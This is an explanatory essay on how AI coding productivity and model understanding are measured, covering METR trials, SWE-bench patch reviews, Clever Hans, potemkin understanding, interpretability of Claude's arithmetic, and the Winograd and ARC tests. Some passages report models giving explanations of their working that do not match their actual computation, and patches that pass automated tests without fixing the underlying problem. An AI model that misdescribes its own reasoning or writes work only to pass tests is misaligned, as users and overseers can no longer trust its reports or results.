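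Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, they could use any AI tool or none. Most chose Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their screens and reported how long each task took. Between February and June 2025, they completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 with it forbidden.

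Developers defined every task before the coin toss. This matters because AI can make people look more productive by encouraging them to write longer code or split a job into several. Here the job was already fixed, and the researchers compared how long it took:

change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1

Becker and colleagues found that tasks took 19 per cent longer when developers could use AI, after adjusting for task difficulty. The raw averages differed by 34 per cent, but the tasks with AI allowed happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts. The table compares the 19 per cent slowdown with what people expected and remembered.

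| | Change in time | A task that takes 60 minutes without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | −39% | 37 minutes |
| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | −38% | 37 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 46 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 48 minutes |
| Measured | +19% | 71 minutes |

The confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 2 to 39 per cent longer. The slowdown could therefore have been as small as 2 per cent, but even that is far from the 20 per cent saving developers thought they had made.

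### Why the developers didn't notice

The developers could tell a long task from a short one. Their forecasts correlated fairly well with how long tasks took (0.64 with AI allowed and 0.59 without), and the researchers calculated the slowdown from times the developers themselves reported. They went wrong only when they compared working with AI to working without it.

Developers find it hard to judge how much time AI saves them because they do each task only once. If a developer fixes a bug in 70 minutes with AI, she has to imagine how long it would have taken without it. The developers' estimate of the time saved after the trial was close to their forecast, which suggests that many kept their original expectation, though the trial can't confirm this.

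The work may also have felt faster because it was easier. One developer said tasks took less effort with AI, and another said he "didn't really think about some of the problems". Others noticed no difference. After the trial, 69 per cent kept using Cursor, so they presumably benefited from it. Becker and colleagues suggest that some may have been trading speed for ease.

The screen recordings show that developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up when AI was allowed. They spent a larger share writing prompts, waiting for the AI, checking its output and doing nothing visible on screen. Waiting took about 4 per cent of their time, and reviewing and cleaning up AI output about 9 per cent.

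Overconfidence may also have caused some of the slowdown. Developers could ignore the AI whenever it didn't help, so it should not have slowed them down if they had judged correctly when to use it. They kept trying it on tasks where it failed. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of Cursor's suggestions, and one developer wasted at least an hour before throwing out the AI's changes and doing the job himself.

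The setting also favoured the humans. Developers slowed down more on tasks they already knew well, and they said the AI lacked knowledge that nobody had written down, such as why an odd-looking line of code had to stay for compatibility with old data. Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations for the slowdown, and found evidence for five and against six, but could not settle the other ten. They warn against relying much on any single explanation, because dividing the data this way leaves very little in each part.

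The trial is therefore good evidence that experienced people can misjudge how AI affects their speed. It is much weaker evidence about beginners or new projects, where AI may help more, and no evidence about later tools.

### Newer tools and missing tasks

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including coding agents. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones supplied more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 18 per cent less time with AI for the returning developers (with an interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more) and 4 per cent less for the new ones (from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). Both intervals include zero, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

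METR doesn't trust these estimates, because many developers refused to work without AI. Some wouldn't join a study that would take it away for half their tasks. Of those who did join, 30 to 50 per cent said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without it. One compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour without AI. AI saves 45 minutes on each of three tasks and 5 minutes on each of the other seven, which cuts her total time by 28 per cent. If she keeps the three tasks where AI helps most out of a trial, the measured saving will be only 8 per cent, even if she times everything perfectly.

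METR probably made this worse by paying $50 an hour instead of $150. Some developers also worked on other things while an agent was running, so they struggled to say how long a task had taken. One developer finished none of the tasks where they couldn't use AI.

The first trial also had this problem to some extent. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant admits that he withheld tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. He could believe that AI had slowed him down in early 2025, but found it much harder to believe that the models available a few months later would do so.

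METR thinks that developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026 than the first trial had found, and that the second trial probably understates the benefit. That seems right, but the size of the benefit is unknown. Developers' refusal to work without AI is some evidence that it helps them. But developers in the first trial also liked a tool that was slowing them down, so enthusiasm is not a substitute for measuring their speed.

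### Asking people, and asking a model

METR has since tried cheaper methods. Between February and April 2026, it surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and founders. Their median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast, but that it multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2, depending on how the question was worded (METR, 2026).

Both answers could be accurate. A researcher might use AI to build a dashboard in an hour instead of three days, but the dashboard might add little to her project, and she wouldn't have bothered to build it without AI.

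Even the lower figures may be too high. METR looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could see the public work of two of them, and was confident that both had exaggerated. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. That knowledge might have made them either more accurate or too cautious.

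METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used an LLM's estimates instead of people's. The model read summaries of 5,305 sessions in which seven METR employees used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the same work. Compared with the time the employees spent, these estimates implied that the work was done 1.5 to 13 times faster.

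In this case, when several employees estimated their own time savings for a few days, every estimate was lower than the LLM's corresponding figure. METR treats the LLM's figures as a rough upper limit, partly because they leave out everything people did without Claude Code. For example, someone who codes four times as fast for half the day and spends the other half in meetings gets only 2.5 times as much done.

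### More code, but not as much more software

A company can count what its developers produce even if it can't establish how much time AI saves them. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year. A pull request is a set of proposed changes that colleagues can review before merging it into the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records of 802 developers to examine what happened.

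Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. AI may not have caused all of the increase. When He and colleagues compared developers' output before and after adopting AI, allowing for changes that affected everyone in a given month, they attributed a 1.46-fold increase to AI at the levels of use in April 2026.

Even that is uncertain, because the developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. Two other methods, which compare users only with people who hadn't started yet, gave average increases after adoption of 14 and 18 per cent, but neither was statistically significant. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a benefit that grows with experience. They also chose an unusually favourable company, with no limits on AI use, so they consider their findings an upper bound on what a typical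 firm should expect.

The developers were producing more code, not just cutting their work into smaller pieces, as Goodhart's law might predict with a target like this. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. But He and colleagues did not measure what that code was worth. Pull requests that fixed bugs grew faster than those that added features, and the records don't show whether the bugs were old or came with the new code.

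Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, examined later stages of software development, closer to the people who use the software. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and compared each one who adopted AI with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The table shows how much each kind of activity grew among developers who had adopted autocomplete, agents that work alongside them and agents that work alone.

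| Measure | Level after adopting AI, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions made available to users) | 1.3 times |

Counting commits gives an increase of 180 per cent, while counting releases gives 30 per cent. Developers spend all day watching thousands of lines of code appear on their screens, and that is the measure by which the gain looks most impressive. Demirer, who teaches at MIT Sloan, told the school that developers said they could do a day's work in minutes.

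Demirer and colleagues explain the difference by the work that people still do between writing code and releasing it, such as reviewing changes. They estimate that AI's output is a poor substitute for this work, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. In a simplified version of their model, with one stage and equal weights, output is

output = (½ × C⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where C is the amount of code and H is the amount of human work on it, both starting at 1. If C rises to 2.8 and H doesn't change, output rises to only 1.24. Even with an unlimited amount of code it would never exceed 1.26, because people couldn't review and release it any faster.

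The researchers also found that the number of new apps rose in most of the four marketplaces they studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any. The extra apps may have been poor, or people may not have found them yet. The data also leave out software that companies write for their own use, which could account for much of the benefit.

### Patches that passed the tests

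Counts of code and releases don't measure the code's quality, which benchmarks usually check with automated tests. SWE-bench Verified, for example, gives a model a real problem from an open-source project and runs tests on its patch, the change it makes to the code. The best models at the time of METR's first trial passed the tests on 40 to 52 per cent of these problems, which is partly why the slowdown surprised people.

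For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, most of which had passed the tests. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written a patch. They either accepted it or asked for changes, and if they asked for changes they gave the main reason:

- **Core functionality.** The patch doesn't properly solve the problem, or has bugs of its own.
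- **Breaking other code.** The patch solves the problem but damages something else.
- **Code quality.** The patch works but is long-winded or ignores the project's standards.

METR also mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of these, so they were stricter or less consistent than the original reviewers. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, which raises a rate of 34 per cent to 50 per cent.

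After this adjustment, the models still scored about 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged their patches than when automated tests did. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Because the sample included only 47 human patches, the true acceptance rate for people could plausibly be as low as 54 per cent, which would still leave a gap of roughly 15 points.

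Some of the rejections were about style, but The Decoder points out that many patches failed to fix the underlying problem. A test checks only the cases that somebody wrote down. Suppose a program crashes whenever a customer's name contains an apostrophe. A patch that deletes apostrophes will pass a test that checks for crashes, but a maintainer who reads it will see that it misspells names such as O'Neill. Maintainers also know which other parts of the program rely on the changed code, and they will have to look after that code for years.

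Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI notes that developers often write tests to check one particular solution, so the tests may reject a different one that works. This seems to have been rare in METR's sample. When maintainers looked at patches that had failed the tests, they found valid ones for only 1 of 27 problems.

METR doesn't claim that the models couldn't write acceptable patches. The models had one attempt, whereas a human developer usually gets comments and tries again, and better instructions might have prevented many of the style faults. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so later models may do better.

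### An impression and an inspection

The maintainers had much the same background as the developers who misjudged their own speed, so expertise alone doesn't explain why their judgement was more useful. They were judging code they could read. If a maintainer says that a patch breaks another function, a colleague can read the same lines and disagree. A developer who says that AI cut her time on a task by 20 per cent has no similar evidence, because she never did the same task without AI.

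The maintainers also had to name a fault from a list, which made it harder to reject a patch out of vague dislike. OpenAI's testers were experts too, but the company overruled their vague unease about the GPT-4o update. Even with stated criteria, experts disagree about borderline cases, as the rejected human patches show. But METR could measure that disagreement and adjust for it.

AI has made human code review scarcer at the company that He and colleagues studied. The volume of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. AI did more of the reviewing instead, and the share it covered rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

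The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes stayed flat, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though some faults take much longer to cause trouble. About half of all pull requests now get a human approval with no comment, and the company's records don't show whether those reviewers read every line or only the title.

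## Right answers and wrong methods: Clever Hans, concept tests and a model's arithmetic

Someone who reads a patch line by line can see how it works as well as what it does, but most people who judge AI see only its answers. A correct answer can come from a method that works only under some conditions, as psychologists learned from a horse called Clever Hans.

In the early 1900s, Wilhelm von Osten exhibited a horse called Hans in Berlin. Hans tapped out answers with his right forefoot, and seemed able to read, spell, do sums, recognise musical notes and work out the weekday of a given date. The psychologist Carl Stumpf assembled 13 experts to investigate. According to Horse Journals' *How Clever Hans Challenged What We Know About Horse Intelligence*, they found no evidence of trickery. Von Osten wasn't cheating, and he believed in the horse's abilities himself.

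Stumpf's assistant, Oskar Pfungst, then tested whether Hans had those abilities. A first report came out in December 1904, and Pfungst published the full account, *Clever Hans*, in 1907.

### Hiding the answer from the questioner

Pfungst began by making sure the questioner didn't know the right answer. To test reading, he showed Hans numbers on cards that nobody else could see. To test addition, he and von Osten each whispered a number in the horse's ear, so that only Hans could know the sum. He also ran the same kinds of test with a questioner who knew the answer.

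| Task | Correct when the questioner knew the answer | Correct when the questioner didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a number | 41 of 42 | 4 of 49 |
| Finding a written word | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Counting balls | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

The results in the middle column rule out explanations for the failures such as tiredness or stubbornness in the horse. Pfungst attributed the few successes in the last column to chance. Hans did better with dates, getting 4 out of 14 right, but his keeper was present and knew those days. When Pfungst asked about more distant dates, "both man and beast were hopelessly lost".

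Hans evidently needed help from people, but these tests didn't show what kind. Von Osten thought the horse could hear questions that people only spoke inwardly. Pfungst found that Hans answered just as well when the questioner didn't put the question into words at all.

He then tested whether Hans needed to see the questioner by fitting the horse with large blinders. Hans got 89 per cent of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner and 6 per cent of 35 right when he couldn't. In another 11 tests, nobody could be sure whether he had seen the questioner. (Popular accounts, including Horse Journals', often misreport the 89 and 6 per cent as his scores when the questioner did and didn't know the answer.) With smaller blinders, a third of the tests were doubtful in this way, and Hans got 72 per cent of those right. Anyone who counted them as tests without sight would have concluded that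 he didn't need to see, and a Berlin newspaper did report that he could answer with blinders on.

Pfungst eventually spotted the signal. After asking a question, people leaned forward slightly to watch the horse's foot, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, they raised their heads with a tiny jerk, and he stopped. The questioners didn't know they were moving, and onlookers who hadn't been told about the movement never noticed it.

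The most convincing evidence came when Pfungst made the movements on purpose. If he stooped without asking anything, Hans tapped. If he asked for 3 plus 4 but didn't move until the count reached 14, Hans tapped 14.

The signal also explained behaviour that had looked like thought. If the questioner's head moved a little late, Hans had already begun another tap and had to pull his foot back. To the audience, he seemed to have caught himself before making a mistake.

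Researchers can test machines the same way. They can hide the answer from anyone who might reveal it, change one possible cue at a time, and look for a failure that only one of the explanations predicts. For example, a horse that relies on watching people instead of adding should fail when the questioner doesn't know the sum. Hans wasn't doing arithmetic, but he did have a real ability to respond to movements that trained observers struggled to see.

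### What people infer from one right answer

Von Osten's visitors made an inference that usually works with people. Someone who adds fractions correctly can almost certainly add whole numbers too, because people tend to learn skills in a similar order, so you can find out a lot about a person from a few good questions. An LLM may have learned the same skills in a very different way, so it may succeed at a combination of tasks that would be unusual for a person.

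Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people use an LLM's answer to one question to judge whether it would get another right. They call this pattern of inference the human generalisation function. To measure it, they asked people how likely an LLM was to answer a question correctly, showed them how it had answered a different question, and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 of these judgements on questions from 79 kinds of task.

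For most pairs of questions picked at random, such as one about a television comedy and one about arithmetic, people saw no connection and didn't revise their estimates. When they did revise them, they did so in fairly consistent ways. The researchers trained BERT, a small language model, on the survey. It was much better at identifying which pairs would change people's beliefs than a simple rule based on whether the first answer was right.

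Some of these inferences were wrong. Llama 2 70B correctly answered an economics question about income and saving, which made people more confident that it could do a line of basic arithmetic, which it got wrong. It also kept track of players swapping positions in one football problem but failed on another with almost the same wording.

A more capable model can lead people to make worse decisions. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which people normally learn before multivariable calculus. Suppose a user correctly gives the first model only arithmetic problems, but gives the second equal numbers of problems from all three subjects. The first model then gets every problem right, while the more capable one gets a third of them wrong.

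To see whether this happens with real models, the researchers gave each prediction a score of

y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

where y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, b is the person's belief that it will, and α sets how much wrong answers matter. They then rescaled the averages to lie between 0 and 1. With α at 1, GPT-4 came first out of eight models with 0.569, but someone who always said "50 per cent" would have scored 0.5. With α at 99, which suits a cautious user who wants to be 99 per cent sure before relying on a model, GPT-4 came last with 0.379. The far weaker Alpaca 7B came first with 0.392.

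Vafa and colleagues have thin evidence for their conclusion that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences. At the cautious setting, nearly all the weight falls on questions that a model got wrong. The scores therefore mean that people would have given GPT-4 about a 62 per cent chance of success on the questions it got wrong, and Alpaca about 61 per cent. That one-point difference could easily be luck, since the researchers used only 500 random pairs of questions. They also used BERT to predict people's beliefs instead of asking people directly.

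The scores show that seeing one answer barely helped people predict where any of these models would fail. This is partly because most random pairs of questions have little to do with each other. People who use a model for months may learn its weak spots, but they would have to relearn some of them whenever the model changed.

### Definitions that models couldn't apply

An examiner makes the same kind of inference when judging a student's grasp of a whole subject from a few questions. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain when this is justified. People misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways. A student who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will define it wrongly and write haikus with the same fault. An examiner can therefore choose a small set of questions that nobody with a common misunderstanding would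 get entirely right. The researchers call this set a keystone.

A keystone can test an LLM's understanding only if LLMs misunderstand concepts in the same ways as people. If they don't, a model might answer every keystone question correctly and still get the concept wrong elsewhere. The researchers call this a potemkin, after the villages with fake fronts that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

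In their main example, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When they asked it to complete a poem in this scheme, it supplied a word that didn't rhyme. When they asked whether the word rhymed, it correctly said no. It would be strange for a person to know the rule, break it and recognise the mistake straight away, unless they were careless.

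Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven LLMs on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. Using a correct definition as the keystone, they found that the models passed it 94.2 per cent of the time. They then gave the models three kinds of task on the concepts they had defined correctly:

- **Classifying.** Is this an example of the concept? The models were wrong 27.5 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50 per cent.
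- **Generating.** Write an example that meets certain conditions. They failed 40 per cent of the time.
- **Editing.** Change something so that it becomes an example, or stops being one. They failed 40 per cent of the time here too.

The paper doubles the classification error rate so that guessing scores 1, and reports the result as a "potemkin rate" of 0.55. A reader who misses the doubling could easily think the models misclassified more than half of the examples.

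One objection is that a definition is a weak keystone. Pupils can memorise definitions, so teachers also ask them to solve problems. Mancoridis and colleagues tried adding correct classifications to the keystone, and found that models which passed this harder test were only modestly more likely to get all ten further questions right. But that is a strict standard, since a model that answered 90 per cent of questions correctly would get all ten right only about 35 per cent of the time.

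A more serious problem is that the researchers didn't give the tasks to people. They argue that nobody who understood the concepts would make these mistakes, but support this only with examples. The argument is convincing for the rhyme, but less so for the psychology questions, where models had to decide whether Reddit posts showed a particular bias and experts supplied the correct answers. Plenty of students can define the sunk cost fallacy but fail to spot it in a stranger's account of a quarrel. Robin Hanson's economics students, who wrote passable essays but failed questions that required them to apply the ideas, would have done badly on this test too.

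The researchers also tried an automatic test, in which a model wrote new questions about a concept, answered them and then graded its own answers. In one case, Claude correctly answered that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then marked its answer wrong. Overall, about 31 per cent of the grades differed from the expected ones.

This figure is hard to interpret, because the models also had to write slightly wrong answers on purpose and then mark them as wrong. In a simpler test, where a model wrote an example of a concept and later judged whether it was one, OpenAI's o3-mini contradicted itself less than 2 per cent of the time, compared with an error rate of 33 per cent on the automatic test. Some of those errors may show only that the model is bad at writing slightly wrong answers.

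The basic argument still holds despite these problems. An exam that works for people may not work for an LLM, so someone has to check whether it does. But the error rates describe models from 2024 and early 2025, and without a human baseline we can't say how much those models differed from people.

### How Claude adds two numbers

A teacher who suspects that a pupil has only memorised an answer can ask to see the working. An LLM will also explain its working if asked, but the explanation may not describe how it reached the answer. For *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic examined the internal computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller LLMs, while it did simple sums.

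The researchers found that the model used two routes at the same time to add 36 and 59. One estimated roughly how large the sum was, and the other worked out its last digit from the 6 and the 9. Together these give the answer, because 95 is the only number between 88 and 97 that ends in 5. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method children learn at school, adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

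The explanation wasn't necessarily a lie. Training text contains many explanations of addition written by people who carry the 1, so a model can learn to produce that explanation separately from learning to add. Nobody programmed the two routes. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) points out that models develop their own strategies during training, and that their developers don't know what most of them are.

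Researchers can record every number that an LLM computes, but they learn little from this because each part of the model is involved in many unrelated calculations. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a substitute that imitates the model's internal activity using simpler parts called features, about 30 million of them according to *Paper of the Day*, rakaar's notes on the study. Each feature is active only in certain circumstances, so researchers can look at the text that activates it and try to work out what it represents. One feature might respond to numbers near 60, and another to the addition of a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9.

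The researchers then traced which features influenced which others between the question and the answer, producing a diagram of the likely steps for that one question. To test the diagram, they changed the activity inside the real model and checked whether its output changed as predicted. Pfungst did much the same when he raised his head on purpose to see if Hans would stop.

These measurements have limits. The substitute only approximates the model, and *Language model mysteries revealed*, a summary of the research, notes that the methods capture only part of the computation. People also have to decide what each feature represents, and they can be wrong. A diagram for 36 + 59 doesn't show how the model multiplies or how it adds when it writes out the steps, and other models may add differently.

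The measurements also don't show that the model lacks an understanding of addition. Its method is unusual, but unlike Hans's trick, it doesn't depend on somebody else knowing the answer. Adults often take shortcuts too, and may still describe the school method if you ask them how they added two numbers. Block would say that the process matters to whether a system is intelligent, but he never said it had to be the one children learn.

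For someone who wants to rely on the model, it's more useful to know when its method will fail. If the rough estimate were off by more than a few units, the model would tend to get the last digit right but miss by exactly ten, answering 85 or 105 instead of 95. A pupil who forgets to carry the 1 would also get 85, but never 105. So a researcher could learn something about the method from the pattern of mistakes, even without seeing inside the model.

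### Failures that came from the test

In 2025, a dispute about puzzles showed that a failure can mislead people just as badly as a success that looks more impressive than it is.

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models, which are LLMs trained to write out long working before they answer. The researchers used four puzzles that they could make harder without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31 moves and 10 need 1,023.

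On easy puzzles, ordinary LLMs did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on harder ones, but beyond a certain size both kinds failed almost every time. The reasoning models also wrote less working as the puzzles approached that size, although they had plenty of room to write more. Giving them a correct method to follow hardly helped. The researchers concluded that the models don't develop problem-solving abilities that generalise to larger puzzles.

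Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, argued that much of this apparent collapse came from the test. He credited Claude Opus, another of Anthropic's models, with most of the writing. His best point was about River Crossing, a puzzle in which pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat without breaking certain rules. The Apple researchers had included versions with six or more pairs and a boat that held three people. These have no solution, but a model that correctly recognised this would still have scored zero.

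Lawsen also pointed out that the models could write at most 64,000 tokens. Each move in the Tower of Hanoi takes about 10 tokens, so the solution for 12 disks takes about 41,000 tokens and the one for 13 takes about 82,000. In another person's attempt to repeat the experiment, a model had written that it was stopping "to avoid making this too long". When Lawsen instead asked several models for a short program to solve the puzzle with 15 disks, they nearly always succeeded, though he ran only a few trials.

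In response, Shojaee and colleagues revised their paper to remove the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. But they pointed out that the models had mostly failed at much smaller sizes. The models failed River Crossing with only three pairs, which takes 11 moves. In the Tower of Hanoi, they began to fail at seven or eight disks. With eight, they typically made their first illegal move after about 40 of the 255 moves, which is too early for a limit on length to explain.

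Lawsen could still reply that even rare errors are likely to spoil a long list of moves. If a model gets each move right 99.5 per cent of the time, it will complete the puzzle with 5 disks about 86 per cent of the time, with 8 disks 28 per cent of the time and with 10 disks less than 1 per cent of the time. A graph of these results would look like a collapse, although the model is equally reliable at every move.

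A fixed error rate per move can't fully explain the results either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the 5-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, almost every time. If it had made a mistake on 1 move in 40, as the 8-disk results suggest, it would have solved the 5-disk puzzle less than half the time. So its error rate per move must have risen as the puzzle grew.

The models' success at writing programs for the Tower of Hanoi isn't conclusive evidence of reasoning, because textbooks and websites contain many such programs and a model could have reproduced one from its training text. A model that can write the program but can't carry out the moves also resembles one that can define a rhyme scheme but can't rhyme. Shojaee and colleagues therefore seem right that these models had trouble following a long procedure, but they didn't show that the models couldn't reason. They also shouldn't have counted the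 unsolvable puzzles against the models.

### Competence, performance and moving standards

The psychologist Chaz Firestone has argued that comparisons of humans and machines should distinguish competence, which is what a system knows or can do, from performance, which is what it does in a particular test. Psychologists are used to making this distinction for people. Someone who slips while reciting 1,023 moves may still understand the Tower of Hanoi and just have lost their place. Firestone recommends putting people and machines under similar constraints before comparing them. The Apple researchers could have asked people to type out the moves without touching or drawing the disks, but they tested only models.

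The distinction can also become an excuse for any failure. When Hans got an answer wrong, von Osten would say that something had stopped the horse from hearing. Pfungst tested that explanation and found that Hans could answer correctly under conditions where von Osten said the horse couldn't hear. Lawsen's claim that the length of the answer was the problem can be tested in the same way. Researchers could ask a model for only the next ten moves from some point in the middle of a puzzle. If it still made illegal moves, the length of the answer couldn't explain them.

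People seem to draw conclusions more readily from a model's wrong answers than from its right ones. Based on their survey, Vafa and colleagues predicted that people would change their beliefs about whether a model could answer another question 46 per cent of the time after seeing a wrong answer, but only 32 per cent after a right one. If a model got an easy question about colours wrong, for example, people were likely to revise their view of whether it could answer a hard one about chemistry. That inference makes sense when judging a person, who would rarely know advanced chemistry without knowing basic facts about colours, but an LLM might well do so.

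People can also dismiss a success by deciding that the task never required intelligence. Critics call this the AI effect, and the computer scientist Larry Tesler is often quoted as saying that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. After IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, its critics said it had relied on brute-force calculation and didn't really understand the game. Rodney Brooks, who builds robots, complained in 2002 that once people understand how a system works, they call it "just computation".

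Critics who change their minds about a test after a machine passes it are sometimes being unfair, particularly if they would have accepted the same achievement as proof of intelligence beforehand. But it can also be reasonable. Many people had assumed that a machine would need broad intelligence to beat a chess champion, because people who play brilliant chess can usually do many other difficult things. Deep Blue beat the champion and could do nothing but play chess, so that assumption was wrong.

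## Winograd schemas, ARC-AGI and time horizons: tests that score results

Around 2011 Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed a task in which a machine has to work out what a pronoun refers to. Deep Blue had mastered chess without understanding much else, and Levesque thought a machine couldn't master this task the same way.

In *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012), Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern objected that a machine in a Turing test has to deceive people, for example by inventing a height or parents. They also thought that free conversation makes evasion too easy. The programs in Loebner's contests produced puns, jokes and clever asides but hardly ever a direct answer, and two interrogators could disagree about the same transcript. The three researchers wanted to replace the judge with questions that any English-speaking adult could answer at once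 and that needed no expert to mark.

### One word that changes the answer

A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in only one or two words. (The name comes from Terry Winograd, who published an early example in 1972.) The best-known pair is:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small.

People see immediately that the trophy is too big in the first sentence and the suitcase is too small in the second. The test uses one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so a program that ignores the word that changes, for example by always picking the first object mentioned, will be right about half the time. A program that guessed would get 35 or more of 50 questions right only about once in 300 attempts.

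Levesque and colleagues tried to exclude cruder shortcuts too. They rejected a pair of sentences in which women stop taking pills because "they" are pregnant or carcinogenic, since a program could learn from word counts alone that "pregnant" goes with women, not pills. Word counts seemed to offer no similar link between "big" and trophies. They concluded that a program would have to know something about how objects fit into containers, and expected the winner to store such knowledge explicitly and reason with it.

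At first the schemas looked very hard. According to the web page for *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, the best entry in the first competition, in 2016, got 58 per cent right, so nobody won a prize. By November 2019 a language model had reached 90.1 per cent on the standard set of 273 questions.

### What 90 per cent proved

*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes how models beat the challenge. Kocijan had built the first program to do much better than chance, and two of his co-authors had helped create the challenge. The successful models had learned from huge amounts of ordinary text before researchers fine-tuned them on similar pronoun problems, of which one team collected about 44,000.

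The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had predicted something like this in a 2011 email to Davis. He expected clever engineers to find tricks for this one kind of sentence without making progress on the problem of understanding language.

Kocijan and colleagues accept that he was right. They had assumed that because people use common sense to interpret pronouns, a machine would have to use it too. But a model might learn enough about how sentences are usually worded to pick the trophy without being able to plan how to pack a suitcase. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) criticises the schemas, as people criticise the Turing test, because a program can exploit their weaknesses without human-level intelligence.

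A model with plenty of common sense would also have scored 90 per cent, so the score doesn't show whether these models had it or lacked it. Kocijan and colleagues were writing about models from 2022 and earlier, and their doubts don't automatically apply to later ones.

The schemas also had a problem with contamination, which occurs when test questions, or close copies of them, get into a model's training data. Davis had put the schemas on the web, where anyone collecting training text could pick them up. One published set of practice problems contains six that are nearly identical to questions in the standard test, and another overlaps with it heavily. Davis kept a further 60 schemas in reserve, which helps against memorised answers but not against a model trained on 44,000 similar sentences.

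### A puzzle you supposedly can't practise for

In 2019 François Chollet, then a software engineer at Google, designed a test meant to make practice useless. He thinks intelligence is the ability to learn new skills efficiently, so being very good at something after years of practice is weak evidence of it. His Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of small visual puzzles that each follow a different rule.

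*Beyond Turing*, in Communications of the ACM, describes a puzzle from ConceptARC, a version of ARC from Melanie Mitchell's group. In the first example, a yellow square is above a blue square, and in the solution the blue one is on top. In the second, a red circle and a green circle swap in the same way. You then get a new pair of shapes and have to work out that these should swap too. ARC-AGI-1 puzzles use grids of up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours, and the official score comes from puzzles that model developers can't see.

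Around 2024, Chollet told the magazine that the best AI systems solved about 30 per cent of the puzzles, while people solved about 80 per cent. He also said that LLMs were "100% about memorization". By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was solving 97.5 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

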